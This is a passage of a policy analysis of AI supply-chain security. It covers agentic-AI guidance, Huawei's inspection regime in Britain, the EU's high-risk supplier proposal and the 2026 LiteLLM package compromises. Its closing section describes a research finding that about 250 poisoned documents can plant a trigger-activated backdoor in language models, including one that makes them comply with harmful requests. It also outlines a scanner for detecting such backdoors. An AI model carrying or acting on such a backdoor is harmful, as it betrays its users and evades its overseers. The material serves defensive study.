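Australia's cyber-security agency first published the guidance alone in October 2025. The other seven agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, joined for the March revision. The listed changes include new passages on quarantining and testing data, testing a model's performance, and revising an organisation's risk management when it adopts AI.

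That list doesn't highlight the most important change for bills of materials. The Australian original described AIBOMs as "emerging" and as a future help in rebuilding models from their parts. The March text tells organisations to "require and maintain" an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, and to choose models whose AIBOMs list their training data sources and known limitations. It also keeps the old sentence about emerging formats a few pages later. Both statements are fair, since a buyer can ask for something that few suppliers do well, but the hospital should expect many suppliers to offer equivalent documents instead.

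The agencies also raised what buyers should expect from vendors, who should now report flaws and incidents to customers when they discover them. They added *ownership* to the things a buyer should assess, because whoever controls a supplier can influence its model's performance or biases, and that control can change hands. They offer no method for assessing ownership.

One revision made the text less informative. The Australian original cited surveys in which about 65 per cent of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13 per cent had reported breaches of their AI systems, and around 25 per cent had been victims of data poisoning. In March the agencies replaced the first figure with "the majority" and the other two with "several organisations". They may have had good reason to drop the poisoning figure, which sounds implausibly high for an attack that is hard to detect. But "several"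 doesn't indicate how common poisoning is, which a hospital would want to know when deciding how much to spend on checking its vendor's data.

### Guidance for agents

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). It deals with AI that acts with little human oversight, a subject the G7 agencies left off their list eleven days later. The main advice, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), is to start with low-risk tasks, give an agent only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

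Two recommendations apply directly to components. Developers and vendors should check that every third-party part comes from a trusted source, and organisations should keep a registry of the agents they have authorised and regularly compare it with those running. With the registry, an organisation could find an agent that someone installed without permission, which it could not do from a vendor's bill of materials. If the vendor's next release let the assistant write into patients' records, the hospital would have good reason to require a nurse to confirm each entry.

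The agencies acknowledge that security standards and ways of evaluating agents are immature. Until these improve, they advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to prioritise being able to undo an agent's actions over efficiency. For a hospital, that means keeping the previous version of every record the assistant changes.

### Is a baseline that nobody enforces worth having?

The ETSI standard's most obvious advantage is how quickly it was produced. The British code became a European Standard in just over ten months, while the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria took nearly five years. But the comparison is unfair to the EU scheme, which came with laboratories, supervisors and rules for withdrawing certificates. ETSI moved quickly partly because it left testing for later.

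A voluntary text can also attract many countries, because signing it requires very little of a government. Eighteen countries endorsed the 2023 guidelines, eight endorsed the supply-chain guidance, and five endorsed the guidance on agents. Three documents are too few to establish a trend, and some of the difference will reflect whom the lead agency invited. Agreement on advice is also a much weaker commitment than mutual recognition of certificates.

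However, a company that ignores the baseline faces no inspection or fine, and one that falsely claims to follow it runs little risk unless the claim breaches a contract or consumer law. The American attestation form was weak, but a wilful lie on it could be a crime. Uptake is also likely to be low. Most software producers in the survey by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, which carries fines, and a standard without fines is probably even less well known.

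There seems to be no published figure for how many companies follow the British code or EN 304 223. National publication of the standard is weak evidence of its use, because standards bodies in ETSI's system have to publish it regardless of demand. The British government's own behaviour is better evidence. In April 2026 it asked companies to sign a pledge with three commitments, one of which was to require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in general cyber security. The code for AI was not among the commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. The pledge covered cyber security in general, so the omission is not a judgement on the code, but ministers did choose a scheme that issues certificates when they wanted a requirement companies could place on suppliers. DSIT also promised to update the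 code to mirror ETSI's text, but its page for the code shows no update since the day the code came out.

The better argument for voluntary baselines is that lawmakers and large buyers reuse them. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that since 4 March 2026, suppliers of smart devices in Australia have had to meet rules that draw on EN 303 645, ETSI's baseline for household devices. The American attestation form took its practices from NIST guidance that had been voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress directed the Defense Department to draw on existing cyber-security documents to the "maximum extent feasible" when setting security requirements for the AI it buys. The firm's lawyers think the guidance on agents may feed into those requirements. In each case officials could start from an agreed text instead of inventing one under pressure.

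It is uncertain whether EN 304 223 will also become law. The EU is already writing different standards for its own laws. Britain seems to be starting with incidents. In October 2026 it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Australia may be more likely to make the standard law, since it belongs to ETSI and has already done so with another ETSI baseline.

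The hospital can already use the standard as a free source of contract terms, which the vendor may have seen from other customers. It should ask for the inventory, the risk assessment of medical-base 2 and the results of the latest evaluation, because the standard requires a developer to do the work behind all three. It should not accept "we comply with EN 304 223" on a sales page as an assurance.

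## Judging the supplier instead of the component: Huawei in Britain and the EU's 2026 proposal

A vendor could follow every provision of EN 304 223 and still belong to a company that takes orders from a foreign government. The agencies behind the March 2026 guidance told buyers to consider who owns a supplier but did not explain how. Britain spent ten years inspecting equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei before deciding in 2020 to remove it from its 5G networks. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let it restrict a *high-risk supplier* because of who controls the company or where it is based, regardless of how its products perform in tests.

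### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned it, but every inspector needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*.

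The inspectors could read Huawei's *source code*, the human-readable form of a program, and could test equipment on networks set up like those of British phone companies. In 2019 they evaluated 42 products and four larger installations, meeting the NCSC's target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw mattered to the whole country, they could withhold the details from Huawei while the British side dealt with it, as they did in 2019.

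From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. For 2019 the auditors found that Huawei had seen three reports on minor flaws too early and had been late in supplying eight of the 57 pieces of hardware and software that the inspectors requested. The audit did not assess the quality of the technical work. The inspectors' findings are better evidence of their independence than the audit, since a centre controlled by Huawei would be unlikely to have produced them.

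### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the Board was satisfied that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in a report titled the *2017 Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" that they had been. It used the same phrase in the *2018 Annual Report*, published in March 2019, and again in 2020, both times about whether Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

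The main difficulty was showing that the code the inspectors had read was the code phone companies were running. A *build* process turns source code into a *binary*, the file the equipment runs. If the binary came from different source code, even careful reading of the source reveals little about the product. *Binary equivalence* means that someone has rebuilt the binary from the reviewed source and can explain any difference from the one the maker shipped. Debian's developers run the same test on their packages, but Huawei took years to make it possible.

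| Date | Progress on matching Huawei's code to its products |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei staff had sent the centre only part of the source code |
| December 2016 | Huawei promises the full code and the tools for building it |
| 2017 | The full code for British products seems to arrive |
| 2018 | The inspectors match one product |
| 2019 | They match eight product builds |
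| December 2020 | Huawei's deadline for all officially released network products sold in Britain |

The Board therefore reached its confident conclusion in 2016 before anyone had matched any of the code to a product. Huawei's equipment may not have got worse between 2016 and 2018. The NCSC similarly attributed a jump in reported flaws in 2019 to the inspectors' growing skill and some badly written components, and saw no further decline in quality.

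Even the eight matches gave the NCSC little assurance, because Huawei had achieved them through a special project for Britain. Its ordinary build process still didn't produce matches, and the NCSC doubted that they would continue. The inspectors also had to examine five versions of one 5G *base station*, the equipment that connects phones to the network, because Huawei supplied different versions to four phone companies. Huawei said all five came from a product line it sold worldwide, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this and could not rely on other countries' inspections.

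The inspectors also found many ordinary flaws. Many circuit boards ran another company's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. Huawei had not noticed the problem and took 18 months to start fixing it after the NCSC pointed it out. By December 2019 the phone companies had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards. In another case, Huawei repaired critical flaws in broadband equipment but added a command that switched off other protections. Earlier reviews had found programmers giving unsafe functions the names of safe ones. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

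A bill of materials would have exposed the old operating system, since anyone could have looked up when its support ended. It would not have revealed the extra command or the misleading names, which the centre found by looking closely at the code.

### What an inspection cannot settle

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded to that year's findings by announcing that its equipment "has no backdoors". That claim goes further than the evidence, because the NCSC's judgement covered only the flaws its inspectors had found, and a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one. How a flaw got there also matters little to an attacker, and the Board pointed out that a range of attackers could exploit the flaws it described.

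IT World Canada noted at the time that the Board's reports also did not cover the worry that a Chinese national security law obliges companies based in the country to cooperate with its intelligence agencies. An inspector in Banbury could establish that a base station was clean in 2019, but could not know what China might order Huawei's headquarters to do in 2025. The phone company would still depend on Huawei for updates, and Huawei could change the product with each one.

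Checking every update before installing it would reduce this risk, and the British centre was in effect trying to do that. This was a lot of work for about 40 people, because there were five versions of one base station and patches replaced much of the code. Checking updates also could not address the opposite danger, that a government might order a supplier to stop sending them.

The clearest example of a government interfering with supply in the Board's 2020 report is the US government's decision in May 2019 to put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to a listed firm. The Board thought this had probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old operating system in British networks. The listing also covered the evaluation centre and delayed some of its testing tools. The argument about compulsion therefore applies to any supplier whose government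 can give it orders, though governments differ in how they use that power and in whether a company can challenge them in court.

### Why Britain gave up on inspection

In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It did so because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from more American technology, and it no longer thought it could be sure of products that Huawei would have to redesign without that technology. The inspectors had not found a backdoor in Huawei's equipment.

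According to the Board's 2020 report, Huawei had begun replacing American parts in 2019, and early signs were that inspectors would need to do much more work on hardware to be as confident in the redesigned products as in the old ones. That could limit how many products they could examine, and so how many Britain could use. The Board added that it had no input into the government's decision. The NCSC had told the Board that inspection with independent oversight was still the best way to manage the risk, and had described the discovery of so many flaws as a sign that the arrangement was working.

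The centre kept working on the equipment already installed. HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported considerable progress during 2020 on the old circuit boards and on binary equivalence, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

### How the EU would identify a high-risk supplier

Until then, the EU had relied mainly on a voluntary set of measures for 5G networks, agreed in 2020. *European Strategic Formulation on Tech Security vis-à-vis China* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE have since declined by only 5 to 10 per cent in Europe, while Nokia and Ericsson have lost two-thirds of their market share in China. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, that would introduce binding rules. It argues that national rules have diverged, leaving some countries more exposed.

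The proposed rules concern *non-technical risk*, which DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) describes as the likelihood that a foreign country's influence over a supplier will disrupt a service or compromise a product. The table follows the order in Freshfields' *Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026) and adds details from Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT Supply Chain* (2026). ICT stands for information and communications technology.

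| Step | What happens in the Commission's text |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | The Commission or at least three member states ask a group of national authorities, the Commission and ENISA to study a supply chain within six months |
| 2. Country | The Commission decides whether a country poses "serious and structural non-technical risks" |
| 3. Key ICT assets | The Commission identifies the equipment and services in a sector that need protection |
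| 4. Suppliers | The Commission examines where suppliers are based and who owns and controls them, then publishes a list |
| 5. Restriction | The Commission bans regulated organisations from using the listed suppliers' components in key assets, or requires lesser safeguards |

According to CMS's *The CSA2*, the criteria for step 2 include laws or practices on reporting flaws in advance, a lack of legal remedies, and attacks by groups that the state tolerates or supports. China's rule that makers must report flaws to a ministry within two days seems to fit the first criterion closely. Officials in Brussels could weigh the risk of state compulsion by reading a country's laws, whereas the inspectors in Banbury had no way to test for it.

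For step 3, an asset counts as key if it performs an essential and sensitive function, if an incident could seriously disrupt supply or leak data, or if only a few suppliers make it. The restrictions would apply to organisations, including hospitals, in 18 critical sectors covered by NIS2, the EU's network security directive.

If the Commission designated a country, every company based there or controlled from there would automatically count as high-risk. Control by a single citizen of that country would be enough, so a firm in Dublin with one Chinese owner could be listed as high-risk if China were designated. A supplier could ask for an exemption by showing that it had taken measures to prevent interference, and the Commission would have nine months to decide.

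Besides losing the sales in step 5, listed suppliers would be barred from holding European cyber-security certificates, helping to write standards, bidding for public contracts and receiving EU funding. A firewall from a listed company could pass every test in a Common Criteria laboratory and still be refused a European certificate. The European Commission justifies the change by arguing that supply-chain security now also depends on supplier-related risks, particularly foreign interference.

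Mobile networks would have 36 months from the list's publication to remove the listed suppliers' components from key assets. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. National governments would set fines of up to 1, 2 or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, depending on which measure an organisation had ignored. The 7 per cent maximum is nearly three times the limit in the Cyber Resilience Act. In an emergency, the Commission could skip most of the steps and ban a supplier's components if it had "sufficient reason" to think they posed a significant risk to at least three member states.

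The ban would also cover products that contain a listed supplier's components. Freshfields points out that a prohibited part could be several layers down in a product from a company that is not itself listed. Bills of materials would help, and national authorities could demand details of what hardware and software products contain. But a bill names a component's producer, not the producer's owners, so somebody would have to compare every name with the Commission's list, which would be impossible for entries marked "unknown".

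### The case against exclusion by origin

Access Partnership, a policy consultancy, objects that the Commission would judge a supplier by where it is based and who owns it instead of by its behaviour. It suggests that officials should have to show concrete evidence, for instance that a supplier had sent sensitive data abroad or helped a government prepare an attack. Without such a requirement, it expects long disputes and accusations of protectionism.

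Chinese business groups make a similar complaint. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU wants a transparent, evidence-based method, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Chinese chamber issues fresh warning over draft revision of EU Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). Another Chinese trade body considers the proposal inconsistent with World Trade Organization rules and wants rules based on how products perform (刘, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 2026). These groups speak for companies that stand to lose contracts, but that doesn't make their point about evidence wrong.

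Requiring evidence of misconduct is a problem because the fear concerns an order that a government has not yet given. A supplier could behave perfectly for twenty years and then receive one, when its equipment was already widely installed. But under the Commission's text, a supplier could do little to clear its name. Better engineering would not help, because the listing would not depend on engineering. Its only ways out would be a change of ownership or an exemption, and the Commission would decide on both.

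Excluding a supplier also causes problems. Freshfields notes that some critical components have few alternative suppliers, and Britain's experience with the old circuit boards shows how slowly phone companies can replace equipment across a country. Governments also worry about retaliation. The Netherlands asked its partners to take this risk into account, according to *ΕΕ* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

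The best-supported objection is that banning one country's suppliers does nothing about flaws in everyone else's products. A German company made the chips affected by ROCA, and no hostile government directed the volunteers behind Log4j. The British centre's work also gave the NCSC a fairly good understanding of the defects in Huawei's equipment, so it could tell the company what to repair. A phone company that replaces that equipment with a trusted country's product may be exchanging known flaws for unknown ones, unless somebody inspects the replacement just as closely.

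Inspecting components and judging suppliers address different dangers, so neither can replace the other. Britain would have needed to inspect its network equipment even if every supplier had been British. The need to restrict suppliers is less certain, since a government might reasonably accept a foreign supplier for equipment that is easy to replace or never handles sensitive data. The proposal's concept of key ICT assets allows for this, and seems better than its automatic list.

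### Member states drop the list of countries

The proposal is still not law, and its most controversial part may already have been dropped. National governments were uneasy about it from the start. A May 2026 progress report from the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, recorded formal reservations from several member states about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. The Commission relies on its power to regulate the single market, but national security is the responsibility of the member states. An adviser to the EU's top court had recently reaffirmed this in the Elisa Eesti case, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

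In late November the governments agreed to delete the power to designate whole countries, according to second-hand accounts of Politico's reporting by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος and by Kitson (2026) in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. Under the Council's approach, regulators would target particular companies, and the EU could still ban or remove technology it considered dangerous. Officials would still consider the influence of foreign governments when they assessed each sector.

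This answers part of Access Partnership's objection, because officials would have to address each company individually. It also makes the rules easier to evade. Under the Commission's text, a new subsidiary of a listed firm would have been high-risk from its first day, but now officials may have to designate it first.

The European Parliament has equal say over the law. Its lead negotiator, the Czech member Markéta Gregorová, wants the EU to exclude high-risk suppliers from critical infrastructure "decisively", according to hearing notes in the EESC's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026) reports that she also favours giving member states a larger part in identifying these suppliers.

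In September 2026, El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* reported that Parliament had cut the phase-out from three years to two, while Spain wanted four. That was probably a draft position, because Freshfields wrote the same month that Parliament would begin its internal work only in the last quarter of the year. Freshfields thought Parliament's talks with the Council might start in early 2027, so companies are unlikely to face a binding list before late 2027.

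### Whether the rules could reach AI

Freshfields' list of the draft's areas of concern includes cloud computing, semiconductors and medical devices, but not AI models. The rules could most easily cover AI services that run on a provider's computers, like the hospital's speech-to-text service, because they resemble other cloud services. To cover them, the Commission would have to treat them as key ICT assets in the health sector and list the provider.

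It is less clear whether the rules could cover model weights that a vendor has downloaded. A ban would apply to "ICT components", a term that may leave the same gap for weights as the Cyber Resilience Act does. CSA2 might define the term more broadly, or the Commission might argue that a model is part of the software that loads it.

The case for such a ban is also weaker than for network equipment. Suppose a company in a high-risk country had made medical-base 2. The hospital's vendor has its own copy, so the company could not use the model to switch off the assistant or receive patients' voices, even if its government later ordered it to. The company could do both if it supplied a speech service.

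The remaining danger is that the company planted a backdoor before publishing the weights, and an inspector looking for one would have a harder job than the staff in Banbury. The vendor can examine the exact file that runs, but there is no source code to read. The nearest equivalents are the training data and training code, which the company may keep secret, and even with both, outsiders generally could not reproduce the weights. Inspection could at least find flaws in Huawei's code, but it would tell a buyer much less about a model, so governments may be more tempted to judge models by origin.

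The Commission has left some of this to another proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is supposed to ensure that the most critical public services run on secure cloud and AI computing based in the EU. As described, that rule covers the computers, so a public service running a Chinese open-weight model in a Frankfurt data centre might well comply.

### Partners chosen by country: Pax Silica and the American export programme

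The United States has meanwhile been organising supply among friendly countries. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. The signatories intend to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement and appears to set no security requirements for chips or models.

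The American AI export programme comes closer to one. President Trump created it in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, which directs the Department of Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for sale abroad. Each package must include hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, applications, and measures to secure the models and systems. The government can support the chosen packages with loans and diplomatic help. The order does not define how secure a package must be, so two groups could offer quite different protection and both qualify. It does leave the department room to set a common minimum when it selects proposals.

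Both initiatives are almost the reverse of the Common Criteria, under which a laboratory tests the product and the maker's nationality does not matter. Huawei's MindSpore holds a certificate that American agencies have agreed to recognise, but it could hardly be part of an American export package, while an American company's model could be included without any independent test. If the hospital bought its assistant in such a package, it would know which country's companies had supplied the main parts, but it would still need to ask the vendor about medical-base 2, the purchased conversations and the dosage units.

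## What a complete record and a valid certificate miss: a hijacked library and a poisoned model

Rules about ownership would not have protected the hospital on 24 March 2026. That morning, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program call more than a hundred AI models from different companies through one interface. Its makers were not involved, but they had failed to protect their publishing password. The hospital's vendor could easily use such a library to pass text to its translation model, and any decent bill of materials would list it.

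### The password that a security scanner leaked

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran to look for known flaws. The build system always fetched the newest copy of Trivy, and in March that copy was malicious. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two further mistakes they made. Every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held permanent passwords for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read those passwords, although it didn't need them.

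The attackers used a stolen password to bypass the build system and upload their versions straight to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install free packages. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and similar secrets, and sent them to a server that looked like LiteLLM's.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI |
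| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 follows |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report from a user |
| About 13:10 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 16:15 | A public database of flaws publishes an entry |

The two approximate times are the time of the first upload plus the intervals given in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a shorter exposure of about 40 minutes, which would mean that PyPI blocked the package before anyone had reported it. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is easier to believe because PyPI runs the site and has its logs, but there seems to be no published explanation of the difference.

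The download counts also differ. PyPI counted more than 119,000, or roughly 800 a minute. FutureSearch (2026), a company that sells AI research tools, counted about 47,000 in 46 minutes, or roughly 1,000 a minute. The rates are close, so the gap is mostly due to the two sources giving different lengths of time that the versions were available.

Neither figure is the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of these installations took the newest version. The rest had *pinned* the library, meaning they were set to install one particular version. FutureSearch also found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

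The best indication of the damage came in August, from the security firm Hudson Rock's analysis of a 153 GB archive of stolen data. The analysis linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anybody broke into its systems. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a larger figure, 434,000 affected software pipelines, but in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated, so it needs more caution.

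The attack was discovered by luck. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin for an AI code editor had installed LiteLLM on an engineer's machine as one of its components. A bug in the malware made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed. The engineer looked for the cause with the help of an AI coding assistant and found the theft. Without the bug, the malware might have gone on stealing for much longer.

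### What the vendor's records would have shown

Suppose the hospital's vendor had rebuilt its assistant at 11:30 that morning with the newest LiteLLM. Its bill of materials would correctly have listed "litellm 1.82.8". The July 2026 minimum elements would also have required a hash, which would have matched the file on PyPI because the attackers had put that file there. Nobody had reported a flaw yet, so a search of the flaw databases would have found nothing. The database entry was published more than five and a half hours after the first upload, according to the copy on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list.

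The bill of materials would not have listed Trivy either. LiteLLM's developers used the scanner during development but did not include it in the product, so even a buyer who had heard that Trivy was compromised could not have worked out from the bill that LiteLLM was at risk.

A signature might have helped if LiteLLM had been signing its releases and the vendor had been checking, because the attackers had the publishing password, which is different from a signing key. PyPI can also attach an *attestation*, a signed statement that a release came from the project's usual build process. A release without one would stand out on a project that normally had them. But LiteLLM adopted signing and attestations only after the attack. One public clue was that LiteLLM's code repository had no release matching version 1.82.8, but hardly any buyer checks for this before installing a library.

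The attack would not have changed any certificate for the supplier's security management. An auditor who had examined the build system closely might have objected to permanent passwords in a shared environment, and that could have prevented the attack. Whether auditors look that closely depends on the scheme and the auditor.

A product certificate would have done better because it covers a named version, the same rigidity that makes Common Criteria awkward for AI. A buyer who insisted on a certified LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have stayed on that clean version, since 1.82.8 would have had no certificate. Pinning gives the same benefit at no cost. The official LiteLLM container image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, was unaffected in March because its makers had pinned its parts.

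### October: the same library with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM took most of the steps a security consultant would have advised. It moved releases to a private repository, signed its container images, and allowed only one account, tied to one laptop in the office, to publish, according to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator. Attackers still got through on 21 October, and "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

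In May, someone at the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the company removed the file but never cancelled the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack from that key to three stolen access tokens for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process and start a release, another's to approve it, and a third's to delete the logs. A rule that two people must approve each release gives little protection if one attacker controls both accounts.

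The changed process fetched its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The company's own system then signed the result, and the signature was valid.

| Instrument | March, version 1.82.8 | October, version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Correct entry, no warning | Correct entry, no warning |
| Hash published with the file | Match | Match |
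| Signature | LiteLLM had not started signing | Valid on the container image |
| Record of how it was built | None from the usual process | Names the lookalike repository |
| Supplier's certificate, if it had one | No change | No change |
| Version and hash pinned beforehand | Keeps the malicious version out | Keeps the malicious version out |

The fourth row holds the only warning that a buyer could have caught automatically. The build record for the container image named the wrong source, in plain text, from the moment it came out. An installer that required LiteLLM to come from BerriAI/litellm would have refused the image. This is a good argument for signed provenance records, if the buyer writes down beforehand what the record ought to contain. A buyer who checks only that the signature is valid gains nothing from the record.

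LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones, which is sensible because an attacker can't steal a key that no longer exists. The change probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, though, because the genuine system did the signing.

The malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz. That is about 470 downloads a minute, or roughly a fifth of LiteLLM's normal traffic at the time, compared with nearly half in March. Perhaps more users had started pinning their versions, though Wiz and PyPI may also count downloads differently.

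### After the warning

An inventory becomes useful once someone has reported a compromise. OSV's database entry, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists the package's name and the two bad versions in machine-readable form. A vendor with complete bills for all its products could match them against the entry in minutes. The bills would need to cover nested components, because LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's engineer as one.

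The vendor would also need its old bills of materials. By the end of March, a new scan might show the repaired version 1.83.0 but not that 1.82.8 had run for an afternoon a week earlier. The secrets would already have been stolen by then, and removing the library would not undo the theft. The vendor has to know which machines ran the bad version so that it can replace every password and key on them.

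Those machines were often not part of any product. The malware could steal from a programmer's laptop or a build server as easily as from the hospital's computer, but a bill of materials for the translation assistant describes neither the laptop nor the server. LiteLLM published scripts that search a company's build logs for the two versions, which was a practical way to address this gap. An organisation that wants to be ready for the next attack should also keep an inventory of its development machines.

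In October there was another reason to keep a separate inventory. The malware ran again every time Python started on an infected machine, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. Checking the installed version with the usual Python command would therefore have triggered it, and LiteLLM told affected users to delete the files by other means first. A vendor with a separate inventory could have looked up the version there.

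Speed matters more than it did with Log4Shell. Wiz saw the October attacker testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines. In March, the database entry took longer than that to appear. A vendor that checked its bills of materials every night would have learned of either attack only after the thieves had time to use what they took.

PyPI therefore puts more weight on prevention. It recommends a *lock file*, which pins every package together with its hash, and a *cooldown*, a setting that refuses any release less than, for example, three days old. Either would have avoided both attacks. However, a cooldown also delays urgent repairs like the one for Log4j. Some updating tools already exempt security fixes, though that puts a lot of trust in whoever labels a release as a fix. Cooldowns also leave fewer early users to discover a bad release.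 If every engineer had waited, no machine would have crashed on 24 March, and discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages. They are probably good enough at it to make cooldowns worthwhile, and PyPI now blocks some packages automatically when trusted reporters flag them.

### A model that learned its own backdoor

The malware in LiteLLM was code, and an engineer who looked at the right file could see what it did. A model can acquire a backdoor from its training text alone, without containing any malicious code.

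In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a large experiment on data poisoning. It tested the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. They trained 72 models in all, counting repeated runs and variations in the amount of clean text.

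The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 *tokens*, the word fragments developers use to measure text. The last column below shows that figure as a share of each training set.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
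|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The number plausibly stayed constant because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. More clean text would then do little to counteract the poisoned examples, and the model would need only a certain number of them to learn the trigger.

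It is unclear how far the result extends. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small beside today's leading systems, so 250 documents may not be enough to poison those. Producing gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. The researchers left open whether more complicated behaviour follows the same pattern in training from scratch, and whether a developer's later safety training would remove the backdoor. An attacker still has to get the documents past any filtering the developer does. However, the researchers found the same near-constant number when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. That is closer to the hospital's situation, since its vendor fine-tunes on conversations bought from another company, and such a dataset is far smaller and is handled by fewer people.

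If medical-base 2 carried a backdoor of this kind, every hash and signature would check out, as with the poisoned table of appointments, and so would a signed training record. The bill of materials might accurately describe the data as "web pages collected in 2025", but a reader would have to find 250 poisoned documents among about 150 million.

A database of known flaws can't help until somebody has found the flaw, and it is much harder to start looking for one in a poisoned model. An outsider could compare the LiteLLM package with its public source code, and a mathematician could check keys for the pattern ROCA left. A model has no source code to compare, and ordinary tests will not set off its trigger.

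Even after someone discovered the backdoor, only the lineage field of an AI bill of materials would link the vendor's fine-tuned model to a warning about medical-base 2. A match would not show whether the backdoor had survived the fine-tuning.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

Buyers have some ability to check a model for poisoning before anyone has discovered a problem. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for backdoors in models whose weights are available. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to leak fragments of what it has memorised. It then tries those fragments as inputs and checks for telltale changes in how the model processes them and in what it produces. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

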